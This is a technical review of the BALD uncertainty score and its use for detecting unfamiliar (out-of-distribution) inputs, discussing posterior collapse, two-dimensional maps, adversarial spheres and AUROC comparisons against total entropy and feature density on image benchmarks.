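*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al.) describes BALD as an imperfect estimator of two quantities that nobody can observe in advance. The first is the long-run gain in predictions, or how far the total entropy at an input would fall if the model received unlimited further data. The second is the true one-step gain in parameters, or how much the posterior would narrow, on average, after one more label from the real data source. BALD can misestimate both because it simulates future data from the model's own predictions.

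The BALD score estimates how much the entropy of the model's prediction at an input would fall with unlimited data. Suppose that this data would single out one parameter setting. The remaining entropy would then be the entropy of that setting's prediction. Since the setting is not yet known, the estimate of the remaining entropy with the lowest expected squared error is the average entropy of each setting's prediction, weighted by the posterior. This average is the expected entropy, and subtracting it from the current total entropy gives the BALD score.

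The uniform belief shows how large the error can be. Its score is 0.193, but if the true probability of class 1 is 0.5, the real long-run gain is zero because unlimited labels will leave the total entropy at 0.693. If the true probability is 1, they will remove all 0.693. The one-step gain in this example is exactly 0.193 whatever the true probability is, because either label narrows a uniform belief by the same amount.

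Bickford Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with models simple enough to update exactly. BALD was closer to the one-step gain than to the long-run gain, and both errors shrank as the data grew. They do not claim that this pattern holds everywhere, but it would explain how a score can be good for choosing the next label and still be a poor measure of the uncertainty that more data would eventually remove.

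Neural networks show signs of the same error. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available examples. The label noise stayed the same, but in three of four cases the expected entropy, which BALD subtracts as irreducible uncertainty, started high and fell as they added data. More data had reduced some of this supposedly irreducible uncertainty, so BALD had been too low when data were scarce. This casts doubt on the view that BALD rises where a model lacks data.

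Neither quantity measures where an input came from. The long-run gain also depends on what further data the model receives. For example, more photographs of digits may never determine what a digit classifier should do with a photograph of a shoe.

### The argument from unlimited data

Li and colleagues argue from this limit that epistemic uncertainty should not be used for detection at all. As data from the training distribution accumulate, the posterior narrows until a single parameter setting remains. All sampled models are then identical, so the BALD score is zero for every input. This includes OOD inputs, such as an image of a shoe given to the digit classifier, which has no class for shoes. They conclude that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not measure whether an input is OOD.

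They illustrate the argument with an image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept the network's features and trained a new last layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation for the posterior over that layer's weights. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection performance worsened, approaching that of a single network.

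However, they plotted the highest class probability in the averaged prediction. The demonstration therefore shows that averaging over models eventually makes no difference to the prediction's confidence, but not how well BALD would rank the inputs.

More data can shrink the scores without changing their ranking. In the earlier logistic regression with weights of 3 ± 1 and 0 ± 1, a familiar input with feature values (1, 0) scores 0.029 and an unfamiliar one with values (0, 5) scores 0.451. If a hundred times as much data reduces both uncertainties to ± 0.1, the scores fall to 0.0002 and 0.029, and the unfamiliar input still ranks higher, by a larger factor. An alarm set to trigger at 0.1 would no longer flag the unfamiliar input, but the AUROC for these inputs would be as good as before. The scores would tie at zero only in the limit of infinite data.

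### Models that stay uncertain

Li and colleagues' argument also assumes that data from the training distribution determine every parameter. Bickford Smith and colleagues treat convergence to a single parameter setting as an assumption. They give strict conditions under which the limit does not depend on where the data came from: the model must be able to represent the truth, the updating must be exactly Bayesian, and the samples must be dense across the input space. Data from the training distribution alone usually do not meet the last condition, because they leave out the regions where unfamiliar inputs lie.

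Li and colleagues do not discuss models that remain uncertain in those regions, but two calculations show what would happen. The first adds a feature to the logistic regression that is zero in every training example, such as a pixel that is always black. Every training prediction multiplies this feature's weight by zero, so no amount of data changes the belief about the weight. If the prior for the weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an unfamiliar input has a value of 5 for this feature, the input's logit has a standard deviation of 5 even after unlimited training data. Its BALD score is 0.451 if the other features leave the mean logit at 0, and 0.39 if they raise it to 3. The posterior has not collapsed, and the score is high for an input unlike any in the training data.

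Whether a neural network behaves like this depends on how its developers train it and sample from it. A Laplace approximation keeps the prior width for an unused weight, because changing that weight does not affect the training loss. In a deep ensemble, each network keeps the weight's random starting value, so the networks can disagree. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights, removes this disagreement by pulling the unused weight towards zero in every network. The unfamiliar input must also activate the unused feature strongly, but Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images often produce smaller activations than familiar ones. In Li and colleagues' demonstration, most features of the ImageNet network probably varied among airplanes, dogs and trucks. That would leave few weights unconstrained, as their argument requires.

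The second calculation uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. A rule called the kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. Suppose that there is one input feature, that the prior for the logit is 0 ± s everywhere, and that the correlation between two logits at distance d is e^(−d/ℓ) for some chosen length ℓ. Let unlimited labels fix the logit at every point in the training range. At a distance d beyond the edge of that range, the variance of the logit is still

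s²(1 − e^(−2d/ℓ)).

The Gaussian process's remaining variance is 86% of the prior variance at a distance of ℓ from the training data and 98% at 2ℓ, and more data from the training range cannot reduce it. Far from the data, the BALD score returns to its value under the prior, which is 0.451 for s = 5 but only 0.001 for s = 0.1. The Gaussian process avoids the collapse, but whether the remaining score is large enough to notice depends on the prior.

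In some Gaussian processes, unlimited data on the training range would remove all uncertainty, even far from that range. This happens with a popular kernel whose correlation at distance d is e^(−d²/2ℓ²), because it permits only functions so smooth that their exact values on any interval determine them everywhere. With a finite number of noisy labels, most of the prior uncertainty remains a few multiples of ℓ away from the data. Whether BALD collapses away from the data therefore depends on whether the model's assumptions let the training data determine its predictions there.

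Li and colleagues raise a broader objection that does not depend on the collapse. A classifier can separate cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes either from a dog, so it may confidently label a dog a truck. In one test, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it photographs of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a detector based on distance from the training features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A Gaussian process with those features as inputs would have little uncertainty about the dogs and give them low BALD scores, because their features lie among those of the training examples.

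## Experiments on two-dimensional maps and interpolated digits

Researchers have also tried to visualize the disagreement between sampled models. If the inputs have only two dimensions, they can compute a score across the input space and draw it as a map. Most of these demonstrations date from 2018 to 2021 and use small networks on simple data.

### A map of handwritten digits

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so nobody can plot a score over all possible images. Smith and Gal reduced the problem to two dimensions with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses each image into a code, here two numbers, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training also keeps the codes close together, so a code between those of two real digits usually decodes to a plausible image.

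Smith and Gal decoded points across the plane of codes, gave each decoded image to a digit classifier with MC dropout, and shaded each point by its image's uncertainty score. They then overlaid the codes of the training images, which form a cluster for each digit.

Total entropy is high and BALD is low between neighbouring clusters, where the decoded images could be read as either of two digits. This is expected on a boundary with many training examples around it.

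Far from the clusters, BALD is high in some places, but the map also has holes, where the sampled networks all give the same confident answer to a meaningless image. Smith and Gal show one such image, which the network confidently classifies as a 2. Neither BALD nor total entropy would detect images from these holes. In other large regions, total entropy is high and BALD is low because the networks are all uncertain in the same way. The smaller activations that Pearce and colleagues found for unfamiliar images could produce this combination. A detector based on total entropy could flag images from these regions when one based on BALD would not.

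The map includes only images the decoder can produce. These form a two-dimensional surface in a space of 784 dimensions, so almost any change to an image's pixels, including the small changes an attacker makes, moves it off the map. Distances on the map are also hard to interpret, because the decoder had no training examples far from the clusters and two distant codes may decode to nearly the same image. The map can therefore show that holes exist, but not how common they are among all possible images.

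### Halfway between two digits

To test whether BALD can tell ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones, Smith and Gal used two methods to blend pairs of test images that showed different digits. Both methods produce ambiguous images. Averaging the images pixel by pixel lays two half-strength digits over each other, which looks like nothing in the training set. Encoding both images, averaging the codes and decoding the result gives a single shape somewhere between the digits, which looks more like the training images.

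Smith and Gal tracked the scores along both paths between one pair of digits. Total entropy rose on both paths wherever the class became ambiguous. BALD stayed roughly constant along the path through the codes but peaked clearly along the path through pixel space. They then made halfway images for 3,000 random pairs using both methods. The two kinds of blend had similar total entropies, while BALD was generally higher for the pixel blends. They plot these distributions and do not give an AUROC.

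The ray calculation could not show whether smaller activations or unusual combinations of activations affect BALD more. Pixel blends probably produce both, and their higher BALD scores suggest that the unusual combinations mattered more here.

However, the decoder generated every code blend and none of the pixel blends, so part of the difference in BALD may come from the way the decoder renders digits rather than from familiarity. The test also suits BALD because every image is ambiguous. If the familiar images had been clear digits, total entropy would have picked out the pixel blends too. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) later extended the idea with Dirty-MNIST, a dataset that mixes clear and ambiguous digits.

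### Whether the holes come from dropout

Smith and Gal suspected that the holes in their map came from MC dropout, which samples networks close to a single solution. They trained several dropout networks from different random starts and pooled the predictions. Even a small ensemble removed some of the falsely confident regions, judged by eye from the map. They caution that the pooled predictions match the true posterior only if the posterior has many separate peaks of similar weight and training reaches each peak about equally often.

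Gal and Smith (2018) checked this suspicion in a companion paper, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, by redrawing the digit map with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives a more accurate posterior than dropout. The BALD scores from the two methods were correlated across the map, but at some points only dropout gave a score of zero, so those holes come from dropout. An ensemble of dropout networks filled some of these holes and had fewer holes than an ensemble of ordinary networks.

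An attacker can find holes without access to the network's weights or gradients. Gal and Smith laid a grid over the plane of codes and queried the classifier at each point. They then sorted the points by distance from the nearest training code and decoded the farthest ones with low BALD. They show three of the resulting meaningless images, which they picked by hand.

They also compared BALD with the density of the training distribution, which is closer to what an OOD detector should measure. Nobody knows this density for real photographs or digits, so they built a dataset for which they could calculate it. They took the codes of all the 0s, 1s and 4s in MNIST, placed a small Gaussian bump on each, and summed the bumps to get a density over the plane. They then drew 5,000 codes from this density and decoded them to make the training images. Across a grid of codes, the BALD score from Hamiltonian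 Monte Carlo had a strong negative correlation with the log of the density.

When Gal and Smith attacked images from this dataset, their average density fell, even while the images still resembled the originals. This supports the view that adversarial images are a kind of unfamiliar image. But the decoder defines which images count as natural in this dataset, and almost any change to the pixels produces an image that the decoder cannot generate. Part of the fall in density may therefore result from how Gal and Smith built the dataset.

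Better sampling cannot remove holes that exist in the exact posterior, like those along some rays in the earlier logistic regression. Gal and Smith prove that an idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples, but their definition of such a network requires BALD to exceed a fixed level everywhere outside small neighbourhoods of the training examples and their natural variations. The theorem therefore assumes that there are no holes. If a probability above 0.9 counts as confident, the required level is h(0.1), or 0.325 nats. They acknowledge that they have not proved that such a network exists, and that for some models uncertainty may grow too slowly away from the data or not at all.

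### Two moons

The two-moons dataset consists of points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Its inputs have only two features, so a map can show the real input space without a decoder.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on 2,000 of these points. The entropy of a single network and the total entropy of a three-network ensemble were both high only along the decision boundary. Predictions were confident everywhere else, including far from both crescents. They did not plot the ensemble's BALD score on this dataset, but BALD cannot exceed total entropy, so it must also be low everywhere except possibly along the boundary. They explain that the dataset is so simple that all the networks generalise in the same way, which suggests that BALD was low along the boundary too.

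Their own method uses density instead of disagreement. It fits a Gaussian to each class's features, taken from late in a single network, and measures how densely the training examples surround a new input's features. On two moons, the method marked everything away from the crescents as unfamiliar. It did not work with a network that lacked residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward past the layer and help keep different inputs apart.

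Mukhoti and colleagues plotted BALD for a simpler example with one input feature and an ensemble of five networks. The training inputs near −4 and 4 had a mixture of both labels, and there were no training inputs between −2 and 2. Total entropy was high in all three places, while BALD was high only in the gap, where the networks' predictions conflicted. A single network's entropy in the gap could be anywhere from low to high. These results match the calculations for overlapping classes and empty gaps. However, the gap has training inputs on both sides, whereas much of the unfamiliar area around the two moons lies beyond all the training inputs. In that area, the networks all extended the boundary in the same way.

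Researchers still use the dataset, now often with the BALD score plotted separately. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) removes a square from the middle of the training data, leaving a map with an overlap between the classes, a gap and an outer region. With ensembles, expected entropy was higher in the overlap and BALD was higher where data were scarce, but the separation was rough. With one approximate method, much of the uncertainty in the missing square appeared as expected entropy, so BALD would understate how unfamiliar the square is. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo separated the overlap from the lack of data most cleanly. The results agree with Gal and Smith's comparison on digits, and this map does not depend on a decoder.

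*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) scores the maps with an AUROC instead of judging them by eye. It estimates the density of the training points, labels the sparse areas as OOD, and measures how well BALD ranks them above the dense areas. The sampling methods it compares behave similarly near the decision boundary, so comparing them there would do little to show which is the better detector. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) maps total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on two moons at two noise levels, with 30 and 100 training points. It varies noise and sample size separately, which tests the decomposition more directly than a single map does.

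A score that is high only along the boundary can still be useful. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) tests a different score, computed from a single network, and finds that it is large near the boundary between the moons and small farther away. The paper considers this a success because the score identifies ambiguous inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues want to detect unfamiliar inputs instead, so they consider much the same pattern a failure.

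### Three overlapping clusters

On some synthetic data, BALD is highest at the boundary and lowest far from the data, the reverse of what OOD detection requires. Guénais, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2020), in *BaCOUn*, trained classifiers on three overlapping clusters of 500 points each. They averaged the scores over 100 points each from the dense part of the clusters, the overlap between them, and a square far away. One classifier used MC dropout, and another used variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest match from a simpler family of distributions.

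| Average BALD score | Dense part | Overlap | Far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.000008 |
| Variational inference | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| BaCOUn | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

With dropout and variational inference, a detector would on average rank the distant points as the most familiar. Total entropy, which adds the expected entropy, would not help. It is only 0.00007 for dropout and 0.04 for variational inference at those points, compared with about 0.43 for both in the overlap.

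Guénais and colleagues argue that the network's features cause this problem. Separating the classes does not require a network to learn where the data end, so its sampled versions cannot differ on that point. Their method, BaCOUn, generates artificial points around the edge of the training data and trains a network to distinguish them from the real classes. It then fits a Bayesian logistic regression to that network's features. With these features, BALD was by far the highest in the distant square.

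They use a Gaussian process as the reference for good behaviour, but its results do not show what an accurate BALD score would be. They list the same value for its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, 1.1 in the distant square, and say they know of no easy way to separate the two. The value is probably total entropy, which for three classes has a maximum of ln 3, or about 1.1.

The result also depends on the position of the single distant square. Because the clusters are symmetric, the ideal boundary between the two nearest classes runs outwards at 30 degrees above the horizontal. Seen from the centre, the square lies between about 41 and 49 degrees, well inside the region of one class. The ray calculation suggests that a square at the same distance but on the boundary might have had a much higher BALD score.

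Dropout does not always show this reversal. In the same study, Guénais and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish wines rated 5 for quality from those rated 7, then made unfamiliar inputs by shifting one feature by about ten standard deviations. The average BALD score with dropout rose from 0.032 for ordinary wines to 0.092 for the shifted ones, while with variational inference it fell from 0.017 to 0.010.

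### Two spheres

An input can come from the training distribution and still fool a classifier. Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, studied such inputs with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one for each class. The labels have no noise, so any uncertainty should come from a lack of data. They trained a logistic regression on the squares of the 500 coordinates, using 1,000 points, and then searched the spheres for the point where the model gave the wrong class the highest probability. Every point on a sphere is equally likely under the data distribution, so such a point is not OOD, and a detector cannot catch it on that basis.

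The experiments compared several ways of getting the plausible models. The most accurate was Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of sampling methods that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The bootstrap trains each model on a resampled copy of the data. The last column of the table gives the wrong-class probability when a freshly sampled set of models classifies the same points.

| Method | Average probability of the correct class, ordinary points | Highest wrong-class probability found | Same points, fresh models |
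|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC, weights with a shared mean | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

With MCMC, the search found no confident wrong answer. At the worst point, the predicted probabilities were close to an even split, while ordinary points had an average probability of 0.976 for the correct class. The bootstrap models nearly all made the same mistake, and so did new ones, so an attacker could prepare the input without knowing which models the defender had sampled. The Laplace approximation gave uncertain predictions everywhere, so a detector based on it could hardly distinguish adversarial points from ordinary ones. Bekasov and Murray explain that many steep boundaries fit the data equally well,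 which makes the posterior flat near its peak and the fitted Gaussian far too wide.

Bekasov and Murray measured the averaged prediction, not BALD, but BALD cannot exceed the total entropy of that prediction. BALD is therefore at most 0.165 at the worst point for the bootstrap and at most 0.686 at the worst point for MCMC. Because the labels have no noise, the actual scores may be close to these limits.

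The last row of the table shows the effect of the prior. A spherical boundary gives every squared coordinate the same weight, so Bekasov and Murray chose a prior in which all the weights vary around a shared, unknown mean. With this prior, the averaged prediction was more confident on ordinary points and less wrong on the worst adversarial one. In a related argument, Gal and Smith argue that a model whose predictions do not change when the input is rotated needs only one training point from each sphere to classify all the others. Real images have no such simple symmetry to build into a model, and Bekasov and Murray expect the choice of prior to matter even more for deep networks.

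## Tests on unfamiliar images

Researchers can't map the score over real photographs, so they test how well it ranks them. They train a classifier on one collection of images, mix held-out images from that collection with images from another, and report how well the score separates the two as an AUROC. In the widest such comparison, BALD beats two other measures of disagreement every time, but total entropy usually does about as well as BALD.

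### Three ways to measure disagreement

Hofman and colleagues derived measures of disagreement from three loss functions. Log loss gives BALD. Brier loss, a squared loss over all the classes, gives the sum of the variances of the class probabilities, which Smith and Gal had derived as an approximation to BALD. Zero-one loss counts only whether the top-ranked class is right. To compute its measure, take the probability each sampled model assigns to its own top-ranked class, subtract the probability it assigns to the class that the averaged prediction ranks first, and average the differences over the models. The measure is zero whenever all the models rank the same class first.

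They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and used ready-made networks for ImageNet and Food-101 (photographs of 101 dishes). The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), Places365 (scenes), SVHN (house numbers) and ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes). The table gives the average AUROC over three runs.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | BALD, dropout | Brier, dropout | Zero-one, dropout | BALD, Laplace | Brier, Laplace | Zero-one, Laplace |
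|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 0.837 | 0.828 | 0.714 | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.550 | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.678 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.876 | 0.753 | 0.721 | 0.935 | 0.892 | 0.894 |
| ImageNet | Places365 | 0.809 | 0.744 | 0.671 | 0.811 | 0.732 | 0.780 |
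| ImageNet | SVHN | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.857 | 0.994 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| Food-101 | CIFAR-100 | 0.990 | 0.802 | 0.921 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Food-101 | Places365 | 0.987 | 0.803 | 0.917 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| Food-101 | SVHN | 0.971 | 0.785 | 0.934 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

For CIFAR-10, they also tested ensembles of five networks. BALD scored 0.860 on CIFAR-100, 0.856 on Places365 and 0.872 on SVHN. The Brier measure scored at most 0.01 lower, and the zero-one measure about 0.1 lower. BALD therefore scored highest in all 23 combinations, although the zero-one measure had been the best of the three for active learning.

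BALD's lead over the Brier measure is tiny on CIFAR-10 and very large on ImageNet with dropout. Hofman and colleagues suggest that BALD does well because log loss penalizes overconfidence. The number of classes may matter too, because variances become small when a model spreads its probability over many classes. If half of the sampled models divide their probability evenly among 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the other half among a different 100, the BALD score is 0.693 nats, as high as if each half were certain of a different class. The variances add up to only 0.005. They have the same sum for an ordinary photograph if half of the models split their probability 60/40 between two classes and the other half split it 50/50, but the BALD score is then only 0.005 nats. If house numbers spread an ImageNet network's probability in this way, the Brier measure would not separate them from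 ordinary photographs that the models nearly agree on. Probability cannot spread as thinly on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

A score can reach a high AUROC in the table without detecting new classes. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet both include porcupines and keyboards, yet BALD separates the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.935. CIFAR-100 images are 32 pixels wide and look blurred when enlarged for an ImageNet network, so the blur may be what makes the models disagree. ImageNet-O consists of full-sized photographs of new classes, and the AUROC there is 0.711 or 0.789. Hofman and colleagues caution that any such ranking reflects both the measure and the images chosen for the test.

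*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) reached the same conclusion about OOD detection, but it is an earlier version of the same work, not independent confirmation. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), from another group, was less favourable. It evaluated a family of entropy-based measures on a broad set of tasks and concluded that measures of epistemic uncertainty have limitations on OOD data.

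Their family includes BALD and a pairwise measure, which compares each sampled model with every other one instead of with the average. Unlike BALD, the pairwise measure can exceed total entropy, so a confident average does not cap it. If 99 models in 100 give a class a probability of 0.999 and the last gives it 0.001, total entropy is 0.060 and BALD is 0.053, but the pairwise measure is 0.136. However, the pairwise measure has no upper limit, so one model that gives some class a probability close to zero can dominate it.

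### BALD against total entropy

Hofman and colleagues' OOD tests compare only measures of disagreement, so they cannot show whether subtracting expected entropy from total entropy helps. Mukhoti and colleagues computed both BALD and total entropy from the same ensembles, which had five networks for the CIFAR collections and three for ImageNet. They used a different Wide ResNet variant for ImageNet than for CIFAR. Tiny-ImageNet contains smaller versions of ImageNet photographs.

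| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Wide ResNet, total entropy | Wide ResNet, BALD | ResNet-50, total entropy | ResNet-50, BALD | VGG-16, total entropy | VGG-16, BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.977 | 0.972 | 0.948 | 0.941 | 0.928 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.899 | 0.898 | 0.890 | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.887 | 0.890 | 0.877 | 0.887 |
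| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.795 | 0.770 | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.796 | 0.721 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.777 | 0.816 | 0.787 | 0.763 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.518 | 0.580 | 0.512 | 0.555 | 0.519 | 0.566 |

Including two further network designs, there are 25 comparisons on the CIFAR datasets. Total entropy performs better in 15 and BALD in 10. Their results differ by at most 0.018 for networks trained on CIFAR-10. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the gap ranges from 0.039 in favour of BALD to 0.075 in favour of total entropy, depending mostly on the network.

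BALD outperforms total entropy in all three comparisons on ImageNet-O, by 0.04 to 0.06, but neither score is much better than chance. BALD's lead is real, but ImageNet-O consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which makes total entropy nearly useless for similar networks by design.

Subtracting expected entropy seldom helps because it can itself be a sign of unfamiliarity. In a curated collection such as CIFAR-10, nearly every photograph clearly shows one thing, so the individual networks are confident about ordinary images and expected entropy is low. An unfamiliar image may make the networks disagree, or it may make each of them unsure in the same way. Total entropy rises in both cases, but BALD rises only in the first. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude more generally that total entropy is a good measure of either kind of uncertainty when one already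 knows that the other is low.

They list ten papers from 2016 to 2020, only two of which tried BALD as an OOD score for ensembles. The others used total entropy, the highest class probability or similar scores, and none examined whether ambiguous ordinary images would interfere with detection.

How researchers train and sample the networks often matters more than which score they choose. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, BALD from five-network ensembles reached 0.872 in Hofman and colleagues' tests and between 0.910 and 0.972 in Mukhoti and colleagues'. Hofman and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.001, while Mukhoti and colleagues trained larger networks for 350 passes, starting from a rate of 0.1. On ImageNet against ImageNet-O, the AUROC for BALD ranges from 0.555 with three ResNet-50s to 0.789 with a newer network and a Laplace approximation. The newer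 network may benefit because ImageNet-O's compilers chose photographs that fooled a network of a different design.

More training data can make unfamiliar images easier or harder to detect. More labels lower the BALD scores of ambiguous ordinary images, which makes them easier to distinguish from an unfamiliar image whose score stays the same. But posterior collapse can lower the unfamiliar image's score too. The tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 use each training set at only one size, so they don't show which happens.

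### When ordinary images are ambiguous

Total entropy performs better on CIFAR-10 than it would on a dataset with more ambiguous images. To remove that advantage, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, in which half of the digits are ambiguous. They made the ambiguous digits by blending codes, as Smith and Gal had done, and gave each one several labels, sampled according to the probabilities that an existing ensemble of digit classifiers assigned to it. The training set has 120,000 images and the test set has 20,000.

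Three kinds of network were trained on these digits and then tested on images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table compares how well two scores detect the clothing images. Softmax entropy is the entropy of a single network's prediction. Feature density is the score that Mukhoti and colleagues also used on the two moons.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
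|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy's AUROC stays near 0.84 because clothing and ambiguous digits have heavily overlapping entropies. This figure depends on the share of ambiguous digits in the test set. If every clothing image ranked above every clear digit, an overall AUROC of 0.84 would correspond to 0.68 against the ambiguous digits alone. The same detector would reach about 0.97 if only one digit in ten were ambiguous. The weakness can therefore be almost undetectable on a benchmark of clean images.

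A single network's entropy can also rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose an ensemble has the same total entropy for a shirt and an ambiguous digit, but a higher BALD score for the shirt. The expected entropy must then be lower for the shirt, so at least one member of the ensemble is more confident about the shirt than about the digit. That member's entropy alone would wrongly rank the digit as more unfamiliar. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which implies that a single network's entropy is least reliable in exactly the cases where an ensemble's BALD score works well.

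BALD should do well on Dirty-MNIST because it is designed to discount ambiguity, but the paper that introduced the dataset reports no AUROC for BALD at separating these digits from Fashion-MNIST clothing. Such a test would also favour BALD, because the ambiguous digits were filtered using an ensemble's BALD score to remove meaningless images, leaving digits on which the ensemble's members agreed.

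### Separate scores for unfamiliarity and ambiguity

Mukhoti and colleagues' remedy is a detector that uses one network and two scores, feature density and softmax entropy. If an image's density is below a threshold set from the training images, the detector labels the image unfamiliar and ignores the network's prediction. Otherwise, it uses softmax entropy to classify the image as clear or ambiguous. Neither score can do both jobs. For example, density can't separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, because their densities are similar.

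The method fails if the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse. This is why LeNet's density detects clothing worse than its entropy does. To prevent collapse, Mukhoti and colleagues try to keep the distance between two images' features roughly proportional to the distance between the images. They use residual connections and spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input and so stops the network from moving the features of similar images far apart.

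On photographs, the density of one Wide ResNet does about as well as the BALD score of five. When the networks are trained on CIFAR-10, density scores 0.979 on SVHN, 0.913 on CIFAR-100 and 0.911 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.972, 0.913 and 0.909 for BALD. When they are trained on CIFAR-100, density does much better than BALD on SVHN, scoring 0.875 compared with 0.770. On ImageNet-O, density scores 0.632 with a Wide ResNet and 0.594 with a ResNet-50, a little above BALD. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, density scores only 0.517, below BALD.

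Li and colleagues' objection that a classifier need not learn what sets a new class apart also applies to feature density. To measure how much this limits detection, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ordinary and unfamiliar photographs, using labels that no real detector would have. For several ImageNet networks, even this classifier could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs of new classes.

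They call the oracle's remaining error irreducible. That is too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one cannot. But a real detector has no labelled examples of the new classes, so its task is harder than the oracle's.

In another experiment, they measured distance from the training classes using only the directions in feature space that best separated one unfamiliar collection from ImageNet. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 on average. However, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for photographs of textures and wildlife. A developer who does not know which unfamiliar images will appear cannot choose the directions in advance, and a general-purpose distance or density includes many directions that do not help.

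Describing the training data more accurately does not solve this. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class, much as Mukhoti and colleagues do, then deliberately worsened the fit by changing each Gaussian's measured shape into a sphere in steps. Detection improved at every step. Feature density may therefore succeed on a benchmark because its errors happen to help there.

The objection applies equally to some BALD scores. In Hofman and colleagues' tests, both dropout and the Laplace approximation vary only the last layer, so all the sampled models receive the same features. If a photograph of a dog produces the same features as one of a familiar cat, every sampled model gives the two images the same probabilities, and their BALD scores are equal. Each member of a deep ensemble learns its own features, so the members can disagree about the dog even if one of them cannot distinguish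 it from a cat. In practice, the gain from using an ensemble looks small. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, BALD reached 0.860 with the ensemble and 0.845 with the Laplace approximation, while on Places365 the Laplace approximation scored slightly higher.

### Confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues also tested scores based on a single network's predictions: the highest class probability, the highest logit, the entropy and the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. BALD needs several sampled models, but these results still matter for it because they show which inputs an ensemble would have to handle differently.

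Some failures come from ordinary images with high uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, but each photograph has only one label in the collection. Li and colleagues used labels that people had added later to find the photographs with more than one correct answer. The networks were much less certain about these photographs than about others in ImageNet, and the AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

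BALD has a good chance of improving on this. If a photograph shows a desk and a lamp, and similar training photographs carry either label, ensemble members should learn to split their probability between the two classes in about the same way. Expected entropy would then be high and BALD low. Total entropy would stay high, so averaging over an ensemble without subtracting expected entropy would not help.

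Other failures occur when unfamiliar images receive low uncertainty scores. On photographs of striped textures, all single-network scores performed close to chance. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks on several collections of unfamiliar images, setting each threshold so that 95% of ordinary images passed. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images also passed, which is better than the 95% expected from random guessing.

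When one network confidently assigns an unfamiliar image to a known class, an ensemble can catch the error only if other members disagree. Mukhoti and colleagues' results suggest that whether they disagree depends on the images. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, moving from the entropy of one Wide ResNet to the total entropy of five raised the AUROC from 0.944 to 0.977. On ImageNet-O, moving from one ResNet-50 to three raised it only from 0.507 to 0.512. Networks of the same design often seem to make the same confident mistake, which keeps both total entropy and BALD low.

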